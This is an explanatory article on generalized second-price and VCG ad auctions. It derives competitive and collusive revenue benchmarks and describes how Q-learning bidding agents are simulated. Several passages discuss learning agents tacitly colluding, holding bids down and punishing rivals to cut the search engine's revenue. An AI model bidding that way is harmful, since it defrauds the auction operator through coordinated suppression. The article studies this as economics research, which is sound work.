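# Generalized second-price ad auctions as a test of whether AI bidding agents learn truthful or collusive bidding

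## The Vickrey auction, the ad auction and the question put to learning agents

Search engines use auctions to sell the ads that appear with their search results. An advertiser chooses a keyword and bids an amount per click. When a user types that keyword, the search engine ranks the competing ads by bid, and an advertiser pays only if the user clicks on its ad. The main search engines settled on a pricing rule in which each advertiser pays, per click, the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2007), in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*, named this rule the generalized second-price auction (GSP). They put Google's 2005 revenue at $6.14 billion, over 98 percent of it from GSP auctions.

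Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues point out in *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation* that algorithms now do most of the bidding, and that many of them rely on AI. Researchers have therefore built simulated ad auctions, let learning programs bid against each other for up to millions of rounds, and compared the bids with what economic theory predicts. The programs might learn to bid what a click is worth to them, or settle on the somewhat lower bids that theory predicts for competing advertisers. They might also learn to hold their bids down together, at the search engine's expense, without being told to.

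### One item: the Vickrey auction

In a Vickrey auction, which the economist William Vickrey described in 1961, bidders submit sealed bids for a single item. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A truthful bid equals what the item is worth to the bidder, and it is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

A bidder with value $v$ facing a highest rival bid of $m$ pays $m$ if it wins. Its own bid determines whether it wins, but not the price. A truthful bidder therefore wins and earns a profit of $v - m$ when $m$ is below $v$, and otherwise earns nothing.

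- Suppose the bidder goes above its value, to some $b > v$. If $m < v$, it wins at price $m$, exactly as before. If $m > b$, it loses, exactly as before. The higher bid matters only when $m$ lies between $v$ and $b$, and then the bidder wins an item for more than it is worth.
- Suppose the bidder goes below its value, to some $b < v$. Again nothing changes if $m$ is below both numbers or above both. If $m$ lies between $b$ and $v$, the bidder loses an item it could have had at a profit of $v - m$.

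(Ties at $m = v$ don't matter, since winning at that price is worth zero.) If a bidder's value is 10 and a rival bids 7, bidding 8 gains nothing over bidding 10, and bidding 6 loses the auction and the profit of 3.

Bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy in the Vickrey auction, so economists call the auction incentive compatible. In practice, a bidder doesn't need to predict what its rivals will bid. This should also help a learning program, because its best bid stays the same while the other bidders are still experimenting.

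### Several positions: GSP and VCG

A page of search results has room for several ads. Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, set out a model that most later work has kept. There are $S$ positions, and position $s$ receives $x_s$ clicks, with $x_1 > x_2 > \dots > x_S$. Here $x_s$, the position's click-through rate, is an expected number of clicks rather than the percentage the term usually means in advertising. Each advertiser has a value per click $v$, the profit it expects from one visitor. In the model, a click is worth the same to an advertiser in every position, and the number of clicks a position receives does not depend on whose ad is there. These are simplifications, though Edelman and colleagues cite a 2004 study that found only moderate differences in purchase rates between positions.

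Advertisers submit one bid each. Rank the bids $b_1 \ge b_2 \ge b_3$ and so on; the highest bidder takes the top position, the next takes the second, and anyone ranked below $S$ gets no clicks. Under GSP the advertiser in position $s$ pays the next bid down for every click, so its total payment is

$$P^{\text{GSP}}_s = x_s\, b_{s+1}$$

and its profit is $x_s (v - b_{s+1})$.

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction ranks the ads in the same way but charges differently. Each advertiser pays for the harm its presence does to the others, with their bids standing in for their values. Take away the advertiser in position $s$ and everybody below moves up one place. The advertiser ranked $t$ would then receive $x_{t-1}$ clicks instead of $x_t$, a difference worth $b_t(x_{t-1} - x_t)$ at its own stated value. Adding up these losses gives the payment:

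$$P^{\text{VCG}}_s = \sum_{t=s+1}^{S+1} b_t\,(x_{t-1} - x_t), \qquad x_{S+1} = 0.$$

With a single position, both formulas reduce to $x_1 b_2$. The winner pays the second-highest bid for each click, so GSP and VCG are both the Vickrey auction. With two or more positions, the two auctions differ, and only VCG remains truthful.

Truthful bidding remains optimal under VCG because the proof for the Vickrey auction applies to each step up the page. To move from position $s+1$ to position $s$, an advertiser must outbid one more rival, whose bid we can call $r$. The move brings $x_s - x_{s+1}$ extra clicks, and the VCG formula adds $r$ to the advertiser's total payment for each extra click. The move therefore increases its profit only if $r$ is below its value per click. A truthful bid outranks exactly the rivals whose bids are below that value.

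Under GSP, moving up a position also raises the price of the clicks the advertiser already had. Edelman and colleagues give an example with three advertisers, who value a click at 10, 4 and 2 dollars, and two positions, which bring 200 and 199 clicks an hour. If everyone bids truthfully, the top advertiser pays 4 dollars per click and earns $(10-4) \times 200 = 1{,}200$ dollars an hour. If it lowers its bid to 3 dollars, it gets the second position, pays 2 dollars per click and earns $(10-2) \times 199 = 1{,}592$. The top position brings only one more click, worth 10 dollars to the advertiser, but raises its total payment by 402 dollars. Under VCG the extra click would add only 4 dollars, so the advertiser would earn 1,598 dollars by bidding truthfully, compared with 1,592 in second position.

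So GSP is not incentive compatible. Edelman and colleagues prove that, for any given set of bids, it also charges every advertiser at least as much as VCG does. The search engine doesn't necessarily earn more, because advertisers who know the rule will bid less than a click is worth to them.

### The three-advertiser example

Much of the simulation work uses a smaller case, which Decarolis and colleagues took as their baseline. Three advertisers have values per click of 3, 2 and 1. There are two positions, with 5 clicks and 2 clicks. Bids run from 0.2 to 3 in steps of 0.2, which makes 15 possible bids, and the auction settles ties at random. Suppose all three bid truthfully:

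| Advertiser's value and bid | Clicks | GSP payment | GSP profit | VCG payment | VCG profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search engine's revenue | | 12 | | 10 | |

Truthful bidding under GSP is a static Nash equilibrium in this example, meaning that no single bidder could profit by changing its bid in one auction. The high-value advertiser earns 5 in the top position, but would earn only $(3-1) \times 2 = 4$ in the second, where it would pay 1 per click. The middle-value advertiser would have to pay 3 per click to take the top position, though each click is worth only 2 to it, and the low-value advertiser would have to pay 2 per click to move up to second, for clicks worth 1.

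But truthful bidding is not a dominant strategy here. If the middle-value advertiser still bids 2, the low-value advertiser can lower its bid from 1 to 0.2 without losing anything, because it wasn't getting any clicks anyway. Second position then costs only 0.2 per click, so the high-value advertiser would earn $(3-0.2) \times 2 = 5.6$ there, compared with 5 at the top, and its truthful bid of 3 is no longer its best choice. Under VCG, truthful bidding would still be best after the same change, because the high-value advertiser would earn 8.6 at the top and 5.6 in second position.

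Whether truthful bidding is an equilibrium also depends on how many clicks each position brings. If the second position brought 3 clicks instead of 2, the high-value advertiser would earn 6 by dropping to it, and truthful bidding would no longer be an equilibrium. In a similar example from Edelman and colleagues, the advertisers have values of 10, 4 and 2. Truthful bidding is an equilibrium if the positions bring 200 and 100 clicks, but not if they bring 200 and 199.

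A Nash equilibrium bid is best against the bids the rivals are making, but unlike a dominant strategy, it may not be best if they bid differently. If learning agents in the GSP version ended up at the truthful bids of 3, 2 and 1, they would have found one equilibrium among many. This would not show that they had learned to be truthful in general, and those bids might stop being an equilibrium if the click numbers changed. Researchers mostly measure competition against a lower-revenue equilibrium, the competitive benchmark, rather than against the truthful GSP revenue of 12. The benchmark's revenue of 10 matches truthful bidding under VCG.

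*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) uses the same three values and two positions as the 15-bid version, but with 29 possible bids spaced 0.1 apart, so the two sets of figures are not interchangeable.

### How search engines arrived at GSP

Early internet advertisers paid flat fees for a fixed number of showings, under individually negotiated contracts. In 1997 GoTo, which was later renamed Overture and then became part of Yahoo, began selling individual clicks by keyword. It used a first-price auction, in which advertisers paid what they had bid.

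This proved unstable, because advertisers could change their bids at any time. Ostrovsky and Edelman's *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* describes the pattern with two advertisers who value a click at $0.60 and $0.80. If the first bids $0.60, the second bids $0.61 and takes the top spot. The first has no reason to pay $0.60 for second place, so it drops to the minimum, say $0.05, and the second drops to $0.06. They outbid each other a cent at a time until the price passes $0.60 again, and the cycle repeats.

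Overture supplied an autobidder, software that did this on the advertiser's behalf. Ostrovsky and Edelman studied bids from 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. They found the resulting sawtooth of slow climbs and sudden drops in most keywords, most of the time. They estimated that a VCG auction would have raised at least 7 percent more revenue on popular keywords, those averaging ten or more bidders. Across all keywords, though, their typical estimate of VCG revenue was about a third lower than Overture's actual revenue. For both estimates, they assumed that advertisers would have bid truthfully under VCG and used each advertiser's highest bid of the week as its value, which could understate that value but not overstate it.

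Edelman and colleagues also consider a first-price auction in which the advertisers have the same values of 10, 4 and 2, but the top one uses a robot that reacts instantly while the other two change their bids once a day. The low-value advertiser bids 2.00, and the middle one bids 2.01 to take second place. The middle advertiser has no reason to bid anything between 2.01 and its value of 4, because the robot would immediately outbid it and it would pay more for the same position. Without any agreement among the bidders, the search engine collects at most 2.02 per click, and would collect no more if the two higher values were far larger.

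According to *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* by Varian and Harris (2014), both of Google, the company's engineers designed GSP in autumn 2001 and launched it in February 2002. They reasoned that an advertiser never wants to pay more than a cent above the next bid, so the auction could charge that amount automatically and save the advertiser from having to adjust its bid. Overture also switched to GSP later.

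A few months after the launch, Eric Veach, the main architect of GSP, worked out a truthful alternative, which Varian recognised as VCG. Google considered switching that summer but shelved the idea because GSP was growing quickly and needed the engineers' attention, VCG was harder to explain to customers, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids above their usual level. The last reason implies that GSP bids were not truthful.

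Ad rankings were less stable under the second-price rule than one might expect. In spring 2005, Ostrovsky and Edelman checked ten keywords on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes and found that the same ad typically held the top place for only 14 minutes. They could see rankings but not bids, so a technical cause is possible, but they thought it more likely that advertisers were still reacting to each other.

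### Learning agents and tacit collusion

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In a bidding experiment, the actions are bids and the reward is the profit from the auction. The agent must balance trying bids whose results are still unknown (exploration) with repeating those that have earned high profits (exploitation). Most of the experiments use Q-learning, a simple variety that keeps a running estimate of the long-term reward of each bid in each situation. The agent doesn't need to be given the auction rules, and it isn't instructed to cooperate with anyone.

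Tacit collusion means that bids stay below the competitive level without agreement or communication, because each agent has learned that if it raises its bid, its rivals will respond in a way that reduces its profit. In the three-advertiser example, suppose the advertisers bid 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 under GSP. The high-value advertiser earns 13 instead of the 5 it gets when all three bid truthfully, the middle one earns 3.6 instead of 2, and the search engine's revenue falls from 12 to 2.4. These bids would not be stable in a single auction, because the middle-value advertiser could raise its bid to 0.8, take the top position and earn 7. But if its rivals then returned to truthful bids for three rounds, it would lose 4.8, more than the 3.4 it had gained. An agent that remembers past rounds and cares about future profit might therefore learn to keep its bid low.

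The low-value advertiser is the weak point in that arrangement. It earns nothing whether the others bid low or truthfully, so they have no way to threaten it, and it could make 2 right away by taking the top slot. Collusion is harder among unequal bidders than in the two-firm textbook version. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) models only two sellers, who set prices as well as ad bids. Under full collusion in that model, both sellers bid the minimum because they get the same exposure for less money.

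GSP also gives bidders an unusually cheap way to punish each other. If the advertisers again start from truthful bids and the middle-value advertiser raises its bid from 2 to 2.8, it stays second, pays the same 1 per click and earns the same 2, but the high-value advertiser's profit drops from 5 to 1. The raise carries some risk, because the high-value advertiser can lower its bid to 2.6 and leave its rival in the top position, paying 2.6 per click for clicks worth 2 each. Under VCG the same raise would cost the high-value advertiser 2.4 rather than 4, so bidders can punish each other there too, but less severely.

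Edelman and colleagues saw this possibility in 2007 and set it aside. They noted that advertisers who repeatedly bid against each other could in principle sustain a huge range of outcomes by punishing deviations, a standard result known as the folk theorem. But such strategies seemed too complicated for people to run, and search engines, which had to authorise bidding software, were unlikely to approve robots that colluded. This reasoning was sensible at the time, but it assumed that somebody would have to write the collusive strategy.

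Later experiments made this assumption look doubtful. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues put Q-learning agents into a simulated market where firms compete on price. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which calls this the most prominent example of algorithmic collusion, the agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish any agent that undercut. The question is still open in other markets. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) reports signs of tacit collusion among learning bidders that had not been instructed to collude, especially where the grid was congested, but calls the result an alarm bell and not conclusive. The agents in those markets are sellers, who collude by keeping prices high, whereas advertisers are buyers and would collude by keeping bids low.

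The ad auction has some advantages over a pricing game for studying this. A simulated market for goods needs an invented demand curve, and the results may depend on it. An auction is defined by its rules, and as Decarolis and colleagues stress in the 2024 paper, these match the rules that real advertisers face. Because the rules are exact, anyone who knows all the bids can calculate what each advertiser would have earned from any other bid. This makes it easy to check afterwards whether an agent could have earned more.

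Under VCG, each advertiser's best strategy is to bid its own value, whatever the others bid. Under GSP, many sets of bids are stable, and in some of them advertisers pay little even without colluding. In the three-advertiser example, bids of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.2 bring in only 6.4, yet no advertiser could gain by changing its bid alone. Low revenue under GSP can therefore come from collusion enforced by punishment, from a low-revenue equilibrium without collusion, or from agents that haven't learned well. Running the same agents under VCG helps to separate these explanations, because bidding below value there never earns more than bidding truthfully in a single auction.

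Ostrovsky and Edelman note in a footnote that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in VCG when the auction takes place once. But when the same advertisers meet thousands of times, VCG may have many other equilibria as well, so an agent that shades its bid to discourage its rivals from bidding higher is not necessarily making an error.

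## Working out the competitive and collusive benchmarks

Judging whether learning agents have bid competitively requires a benchmark, preferably calculated before any simulation starts. Under GSP this takes some care, because the auction has many equilibria. The three-advertiser example is small enough to work through completely. Its benchmark bids and their revenue of 10 come from Decarolis and colleagues, and the other figures are calculated from the auction rules.

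### The lowest-revenue locally envy-free equilibrium

A static Nash equilibrium is locally envy-free if no advertiser would rather have the position just above its own at the price that position now costs. For the advertiser in position $i$, this means

$$x_i\,(v_i - b_{i+1}) \;\ge\; x_{i-1}\,(v_i - b_i).$$

The left side is what the advertiser earns now, and the right side is what it would earn one position higher if it paid $b_i$ per click, as the advertiser there does. This condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, because an advertiser that actually moved up would have to outbid the one above it and pay that rival's bid, $b_{i-1}$, which is higher than $b_i$.

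Edelman and colleagues justified the extra condition by arguing that an advertiser can squeeze the one above it. The lower advertiser raises its bid to just below the next bid up, which costs it nothing and makes the higher advertiser pay more. The worst the higher advertiser can do in return is bid slightly less, so that the two swap places. A lower advertiser that envied the higher position would welcome the swap, so it risks nothing by squeezing. Bids should therefore keep moving until no advertiser envies the position above.

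Many sets of bids usually satisfy this condition, and the competitive benchmark is the one with the lowest revenue. To find it, let $P_i = x_i b_{i+1}$ be the total payment in position $i$. The condition then becomes

$$P_{i-1} \;\ge\; P_i + v_i\,(x_{i-1} - x_i).$$

So moving up one position must cost at least as much as the extra clicks are worth to the advertiser below. Adding up these steps from the bottom of the page gives

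$$P_s \;\ge\; \sum_{t=s+1}^{S+1} v_t\,(x_{t-1} - x_t),$$

and the right side is exactly the VCG payment when everyone bids truthfully. No locally envy-free equilibrium can therefore bring in less than truthful VCG, which *Bidding to the Top* also proves. Revenue is lowest when every step holds with equality. Putting the bids back in place of the payments and solving for $b_i$ gives the recursion

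$$b_i = v_i - \frac{x_i}{x_{i-1}}\,(v_i - b_{i+1}).$$

The recursion starts from the highest losing advertiser, which gets no clicks and bids its value, and works upwards. It doesn't determine the top bid, which can be anything above $b_2$ because nobody pays it.

In the three-advertiser example, the low-value advertiser bids 1, the middle-value advertiser bids $2 - \tfrac{2}{5}(2-1) = 1.6$, and the high-value advertiser bids anything above that. The search engine collects $5 \times 1.6 = 8$ from the top position and $2 \times 1 = 2$ from the second, the same payments as under truthful VCG. The middle-value advertiser earns 2 in the second position and would also earn $5 \times (2 - 1.6) = 2$ in the top position at the current price, so it has no reason to push that price higher. Truthful bids under GSP bring in 12 instead of 10 only because the middle-value advertiser bids 2 instead of 1.6.

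With more positions, the gap between value and bid widens towards the top of the page. Decarolis and colleagues give an example with five advertisers, who have values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four positions with 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. The four lowest-value advertisers bid 1, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.15, in ascending order of value, so the lowest bids its full value and the second-highest bids 0.85 below its value. Total revenue is 96, compared with 122 if everyone bid truthfully under GSP.

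The benchmark is a cautious choice among the envy-free equilibria. In the three-advertiser example, the middle-value advertiser could also bid 1.8 or 2, giving revenue of 11 or 12, and no advertiser would envy another. Revenue could reach 17, but only if the low-value advertiser bid 2 for clicks worth 1 to it.

### Static equilibria with much lower revenue

Without the envy condition, bids can be much lower. The low-value advertiser gets no clicks, so it will move up whenever the second position costs less than 1 per click. To keep it out, the middle-value advertiser must bid at least 1. The low-value advertiser, however, loses nothing by bidding only 0.2. With bids of 1 and 0.2, revenue is $5 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 5.4$.

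This is a static Nash equilibrium if the top bid is at least 1.4. The high-value advertiser earns 10 and would earn only 5.6 in second position. The middle-value advertiser earns 3.6 in second position. It would earn 3 by outbidding a top bid of 1.4, but 4 by outbidding a top bid of 1.2, so it would move in the latter case. The low-value advertiser would break even at best by moving up. No pure-strategy equilibrium on the grid brings in less than 5.4.

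Of the 750 combinations of bids in which nobody bids above its value, 200 are static Nash equilibria, and 160 of the 200 bring in less than 10. Their median revenue is 8.2. Only 18 are locally envy-free. Many of the 200 differ only in the top bid, and counting them doesn't tell us which ones learning agents are likely to reach. Still, revenue below 10 doesn't prove collusion.

The same thing happens in larger auctions. In *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions*, Thompson and Leyton-Brown (2014) drew advertisers' values at random and computed the equilibria on a grid of possible bids. Most of their games had hundreds or thousands of Nash equilibria without randomised bids, but no envy-free equilibrium. In the standard model, GSP raised more revenue than VCG in the best equilibrium for the search engine, slightly less in the median equilibrium, and much less in the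 worst. Across all their models, the best equilibrium raised about twice as much as the worst, a bigger difference than they found between auction designs.

A bid grid can rule out envy-free equilibria. If the low-value advertiser in the example valued a click at 1.1 instead of 1 and never bid above its value, its highest possible bid would be 1.0. The second position would then cost 1.0 per click, and the low-value advertiser would envy whoever held it. In the original example, the benchmark bids of 1.6 and 1 happen to fall on the grid. Anyone who changes the values or clicks should check that the new benchmark bids do too, or agents might miss the benchmark because they cannot bid it.

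VCG also has untruthful equilibria. If the three advertisers bid 2, 1 and 0.2, all well below their values, none can gain by changing only its own bid. The top position costs $1 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 2 = 3.4$ in total and the second costs 0.4, so the search engine collects 3.8 instead of 10. The middle-value advertiser earns 3.6 and would earn the same in the top position. The low-value advertiser would have to pay 1 per click to move up, which is what a click is worth to it.

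Truthful bids are therefore expected under VCG because they are a dominant strategy, not just because they form an equilibrium. The middle-value advertiser does as well by bidding 1 as by bidding its true value of 2 only while the low-value advertiser bids below 1. Once its rivals' bids have settled, a learning agent may earn the same profit from either bid and so have no incentive to return to bidding its true value.

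Dütting, Fischer and Parkes (2011), in *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design*, prove that revenue can fall much further in other auctions. For any amount that truthful VCG would raise, they can construct a case in which GSP and VCG each have an equilibrium with revenue arbitrarily close to zero. Their cases have three advertisers and three positions. One advertiser bids its full value and the other two bid next to nothing. Those two get the lower positions almost free, and to reach the top they would have to pay everything the clicks are worth to them. The earlier three-advertiser example has only two positions, and the advertiser left without one keeps the second bid from falling below 1.

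### Is 10 the right standard of competition?

Edelman and colleagues analysed a hypothetical auction that gives one reason to call 10 the competitive level, despite the many other equilibria. A clock shows a rising price per click, and each advertiser decides when to drop out. The last one left gets the top position and pays the price at which the next-to-last dropped out, and so on down the page. They proved that only one equilibrium has drop-out prices that vary continuously with the advertisers' values, and that these prices follow the recursion above. In the example, the low-value advertiser leaves at 1 and the middle-value advertiser at 1.6. This result doesn't require advertisers to know one another's values. But no search engine runs such a clock, so the result helps show which equilibrium is plausible, not how bidders reach it.

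Cary, Das and colleagues (2014), in *Convergence of Position Auctions under Myopic Best-Response Dynamics*, show that bids in repeated auctions converge to an envy-free equilibrium when advertisers respond to their rivals' current bids without considering the future. This reasonably describes competition without collusion, since threats can't deter a bidder that ignores the future. Decarolis and colleagues add that the benchmark agrees with the bidding advice in a Google tutorial given by Varian.

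Dütting and colleagues are not convinced by the squeezing argument, because the advertiser being squeezed may have no reason to retaliate. In the equilibrium with bids of 1.4, 1.0 and 0.2, if the middle-value advertiser raises its bid to 1.2, the high-value advertiser's profit falls from 10 to 9. Dropping to second place would leave it with only 5.6, so it will stay in first place and the middle-value advertiser will gain nothing. This objection seems right, and it means that self-interest in a single auction doesn't push bids up to the benchmark.

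They also argue that an advertiser might refrain from squeezing a rival to keep prices low in the long run. This is a weaker objection to using the benchmark in a collusion test, because holding back for that reason is tacit collusion, which a competitive benchmark should exclude.

Dütting and colleagues propose a milder condition, which rules out only equilibria where the ads are in the wrong order. Suppose the middle-value advertiser holds the top position with a bid of 2, while the high-value advertiser bids 1 and the low-value advertiser bids 0.2. Here too, no advertiser can gain by changing only its own bid. But if the high-value advertiser raises its bid to 1.4, the middle-value advertiser does better by dropping to second place with a bid of 1.2. The high-value advertiser then earns 9 instead of 5.6. Squeezing does work in this case, because the squeezed advertiser is better off giving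 way. Yet the condition removes only 4 of the 200 equilibria in the example, and revenue can still be as low as 5.4.

The benchmark also assumes the simple click model, in which the number of clicks depends only on the position. *GSP with General Independent Click-Through-Rates* (2014) lets each advertiser have its own click-through rate in each position, and shows that an envy-free equilibrium may not exist in that case.

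Advertisers would pay a total of 10 if competition worked as Edelman and colleagues describe, and the lowest revenue possible in a static equilibrium is 5.4. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), which studies single-item auctions, defines tacit collusion as an equilibrium with less revenue than repeated play of the static Nash equilibrium. Under GSP, that threshold could be either number, depending on the static equilibrium chosen, so researchers who define collusion need to say which they mean.

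### What repetition adds

When the same advertisers meet repeatedly, the folk theorem suggests that they might sustain even lower bids. In the version that *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) quotes, an equilibrium of a long enough repeated game can approximate, on average, almost any outcome that is feasible and gives each player at least what that player can secure alone. The second condition matters a lot in the three-advertiser example.

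The low-value advertiser can always secure a profit of zero by bidding the minimum, so if the others leave it without clicks forever, they have nothing to threaten it with. Suppose the middle-value advertiser bids 0.8. The low-value advertiser can bid 1, take the second position at 0.8 per click and earn 0.4. Whatever happens afterwards, it has come out ahead. The second-highest bid therefore can't stay below 1, and revenue can't stay below $5 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.2 = 5.4$. This is the same floor as in the static auction. As long as the low-value advertiser is shut out, threats can't bring revenue any lower than it could have gone without them. (For VCG the same reasoning gives 3.8.)

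To lower revenue further, the other two advertisers have to give the low-value advertiser a share of the clicks. The simplest way is for everyone to bid 0.2 and let the random tie-break decide. Revenue is then $7 \times 0.2 = 1.4$, the lowest possible. Each advertiser gets $7/3$ clicks on average, so the profits are about 6.5, 4.2 and 1.9. But the high-value advertiser earns 7 at the competitive benchmark, so this collusion would make it worse off, and the threat of returning to the benchmark would not keep it from deviating. Only a harsher threat could sustain the collusion, such as truthful bidding forever, which would leave the high-value advertiser with 5 per round. That threat works if the advertisers value a profit one round later at 83 percent or more of the same profit now.

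Equal sharing is natural in the single-item setting of *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, where two identical bidders can both bid the minimum and each win half the time, or take turns winning. With unequal bidders, a tie-break is wasteful because it often gives the top position to an advertiser that values it least.

The advertisers do better by taking turns. Suppose the high-value advertiser always bids 3. In three rounds out of four, the middle-value advertiser bids 0.4 and the low-value advertiser bids 0.2, and in the fourth they swap bids. The high-value advertiser earns 13 per round, the middle one averages 2.7 and the low one averages 0.4, so all three earn more than at the benchmark. The search engine gets 2.4 per round.

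*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) restates the standard test, under which collusion holds if a bidder gains less from deviating once than it loses from the punishment. Suppose the punishment is a permanent return to the competitive benchmark and each round counts 95 percent as much as the one before, which is the discount factor that Decarolis and colleagues use.

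- The high-value advertiser already has the top position at 0.4 per click and has nothing to gain.
- If the middle-value advertiser takes the second position out of turn, it gains 3.2 at once and loses about 14.6 in discounted future profit.
- The low-value advertiser can gain 1.2 by jumping the queue, and would lose at least 7.4.

So the arrangement is an equilibrium of the repeated game. The low-value advertiser's share could be much smaller, since one turn in every 17 rounds would be enough to keep it in the arrangement. An even split would fail because the middle-value advertiser would average 1.8, and it can get 2 by competing.

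The calculation shows that incentives for collusion exist, but it doesn't show whether agents would learn such a scheme. Nobody tells them whose turn it is, and an agent that remembers only the previous round couldn't tell from these bids when the fourth round is due.

Earlier work on ad auctions leaves a similar gap. *A Novel Bid Optimizer for Sponsored Search Auctions* (2009) argues from folk theorems that collusion against the search engine could be stable, but does not tie this to a particular strategy. In *Equilibrium Analysis of Dynamic Bidding in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Vorobeychik and Reeves (2007) constructed a collusive strategy for a repeated auction in which advertisers know one another's values. The strategy gives every bidder a high profit, and they found empirically that it was sustainable over a range of settings, but did not prove this in general. They also simulated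 a game in which advertisers could choose only among a few simple bidding rules. In that game, a rule that would have been profitable for everyone could not be sustained as an equilibrium, while one whose bids converge was very stable against deviations.

The outcomes for the example are as follows. Profits are in order of the advertisers' values, and the turn-taking figures are averages per round.

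| Outcome | Second and third bids | Revenue | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful bids, GSP | 2, 1 | 12 | 5, 2, 0 |
| Competitive benchmark, GSP | 1.6, 1 | 10 | 7, 2, 0 |
| Truthful bids, VCG | 2, 1 | 10 | 7, 2, 0 |
| Lowest static equilibrium, GSP | 1, 0.2 | 5.4 | 10, 3.6, 0 |
| Lowest static equilibrium, VCG | 1, 0.2 | 3.8 | 11.6, 3.6, 0 |
| Taking turns, GSP | 0.4, 0.2 | 2.4 | 13, 2.7, 0.4 |
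| Everyone at the minimum, GSP | 0.2, 0.2 | 1.4 | 6.5, 4.2, 1.9 |

### Measuring bid suppression

Studies of pricing algorithms often put collusion on a percentage scale. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), for instance, an index is 0 percent when the players are at the static Nash equilibrium and 100 percent when they reach the monopoly outcome. For an ad auction, the equivalent is to ask how far revenue $R$ has fallen from the competitive benchmark towards some floor:

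$$\text{bid suppression} = \frac{R_{\text{benchmark}} - R}{R_{\text{benchmark}} - R_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The score is zero at a revenue of 10 and negative above it, so it would be negative for truthful GSP bids. The size of any other score depends on the floor. The next table shows the scores under three floors for the average revenues of 7.2 and 8.76 that Decarolis and colleagues obtained with two kinds of agent.

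| Floor | Suppression at 7.2 | Suppression at 8.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4, lowest static equilibrium | 61% | 27% |
| 2.4, taking turns | 37% | 16% |
| 1.4, everyone at the minimum | 33% | 14% |

The same simulation can thus seem to show a mild drop in revenue or a fall most of the way to the floor, depending on which floor is used. Percentages alone are hard to compare across papers, so researchers should also report the floor, the raw revenue and the bids. A score on this scale measures how low the bids are but doesn't explain why. Revenue of 7.2 is still well within the range of static equilibria, so researchers need to test for punishment to tell whether the agents are colluding.

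The minimum-bid floor does not maximize the advertisers' joint profit, so it is not equivalent to the monopoly outcome in a pricing game. Bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give the three advertisers a total profit of 16.6, the most they can earn between them. If they all bid 0.2, they earn only 12.6, because the ads are often in the wrong order. On a scale of total profit from 9 at the competitive benchmark to 16.6, the floor would count as 47 percent collusion, even though the search engine's revenue could not be any lower.

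## Choosing the agents and what they can see

The revenues of 7.2 and 8.76 scored above came from auctions with the same three advertisers, two positions and 15 possible bids, but different agents. Decarolis and colleagues let one group see every past bid and remember the last round, and showed the other group only its own profits. The choice of agents partly determines what they can learn, so it needs as much care as the choice of auction.

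### The Q-learning update

A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each bid it can make. The entry $Q(s,b)$ estimates the total profit, now and later, from bidding $b$ in situation $s$ and then making the best bids the agent knows. After each auction the agent revises the entry it has just used:

$$Q(s,b) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,b) + \alpha\,\Bigl[\,r + \delta \max_{b'} Q(s',b')\,\Bigr]$$

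- $r$ is the profit from the auction that has just finished.
- $s'$ is the new situation, and $\max_{b'} Q(s',b')$ is the highest entry in its row, the agent's estimate of what it can earn from there.
- $\delta$ is the discount factor, the weight on profit one round later.
- $\alpha$, the learning rate, sets how far the entry moves towards the new figure.

Take the earlier bids of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, where the middle-value agent can earn 7 instead of 3.6 by raising its bid to 0.8. Suppose its rivals have learned to respond with truthful bids for good, which leaves it 2 per round. At $\delta = 0.95$, a profit of 2 in every future round is worth $2/(1-0.95) = 40$. If the entry for 0.8 stood at 60 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, it becomes

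$$0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times (7 + 0.95 \times 40) = 58.5.$$

The bid's table entry falls, even though the bid nearly doubled the agent's profit. With enough repetitions the entry would approach 45, whereas earning 3.6 in every round is worth 72, so the agent goes back to bidding 0.4. Retaliation lowers the entry through the future term. With $\delta = 0$ that term disappears, and the agent compares only the immediate profits, 7 and 3.6.

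After $n$ updates, an entry's starting value has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^n$. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is 35 percent after ten updates and less than 1 percent after 44. An agent with a higher rate learns faster but also forgets faster. Most of this work follows the pricing experiment in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020). They warn that high rates can disrupt learning while the agents are still experimenting a lot. They also point out that lowering the discount factor $\delta$ speeds up an agent's updating as well as making it less patient.

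Most studies make an agent explore by having it bid at random with probability $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$ in round $t$ and otherwise choose the bid with the highest entry in its table. Decarolis and colleagues set $\beta$ at $8.137 \times 10^{-7}$ for runs of up to 15 million rounds. At that rate, half of an agent's bids are still random after about 850,000 rounds, and 1 percent after 5.7 million. The decline has to be slow because the table is large, but each agent's random bids also disturb the profits that the others must estimate. Decarolis and colleagues report that agents don't settle while a rival bids at random even 1 percent of the time.

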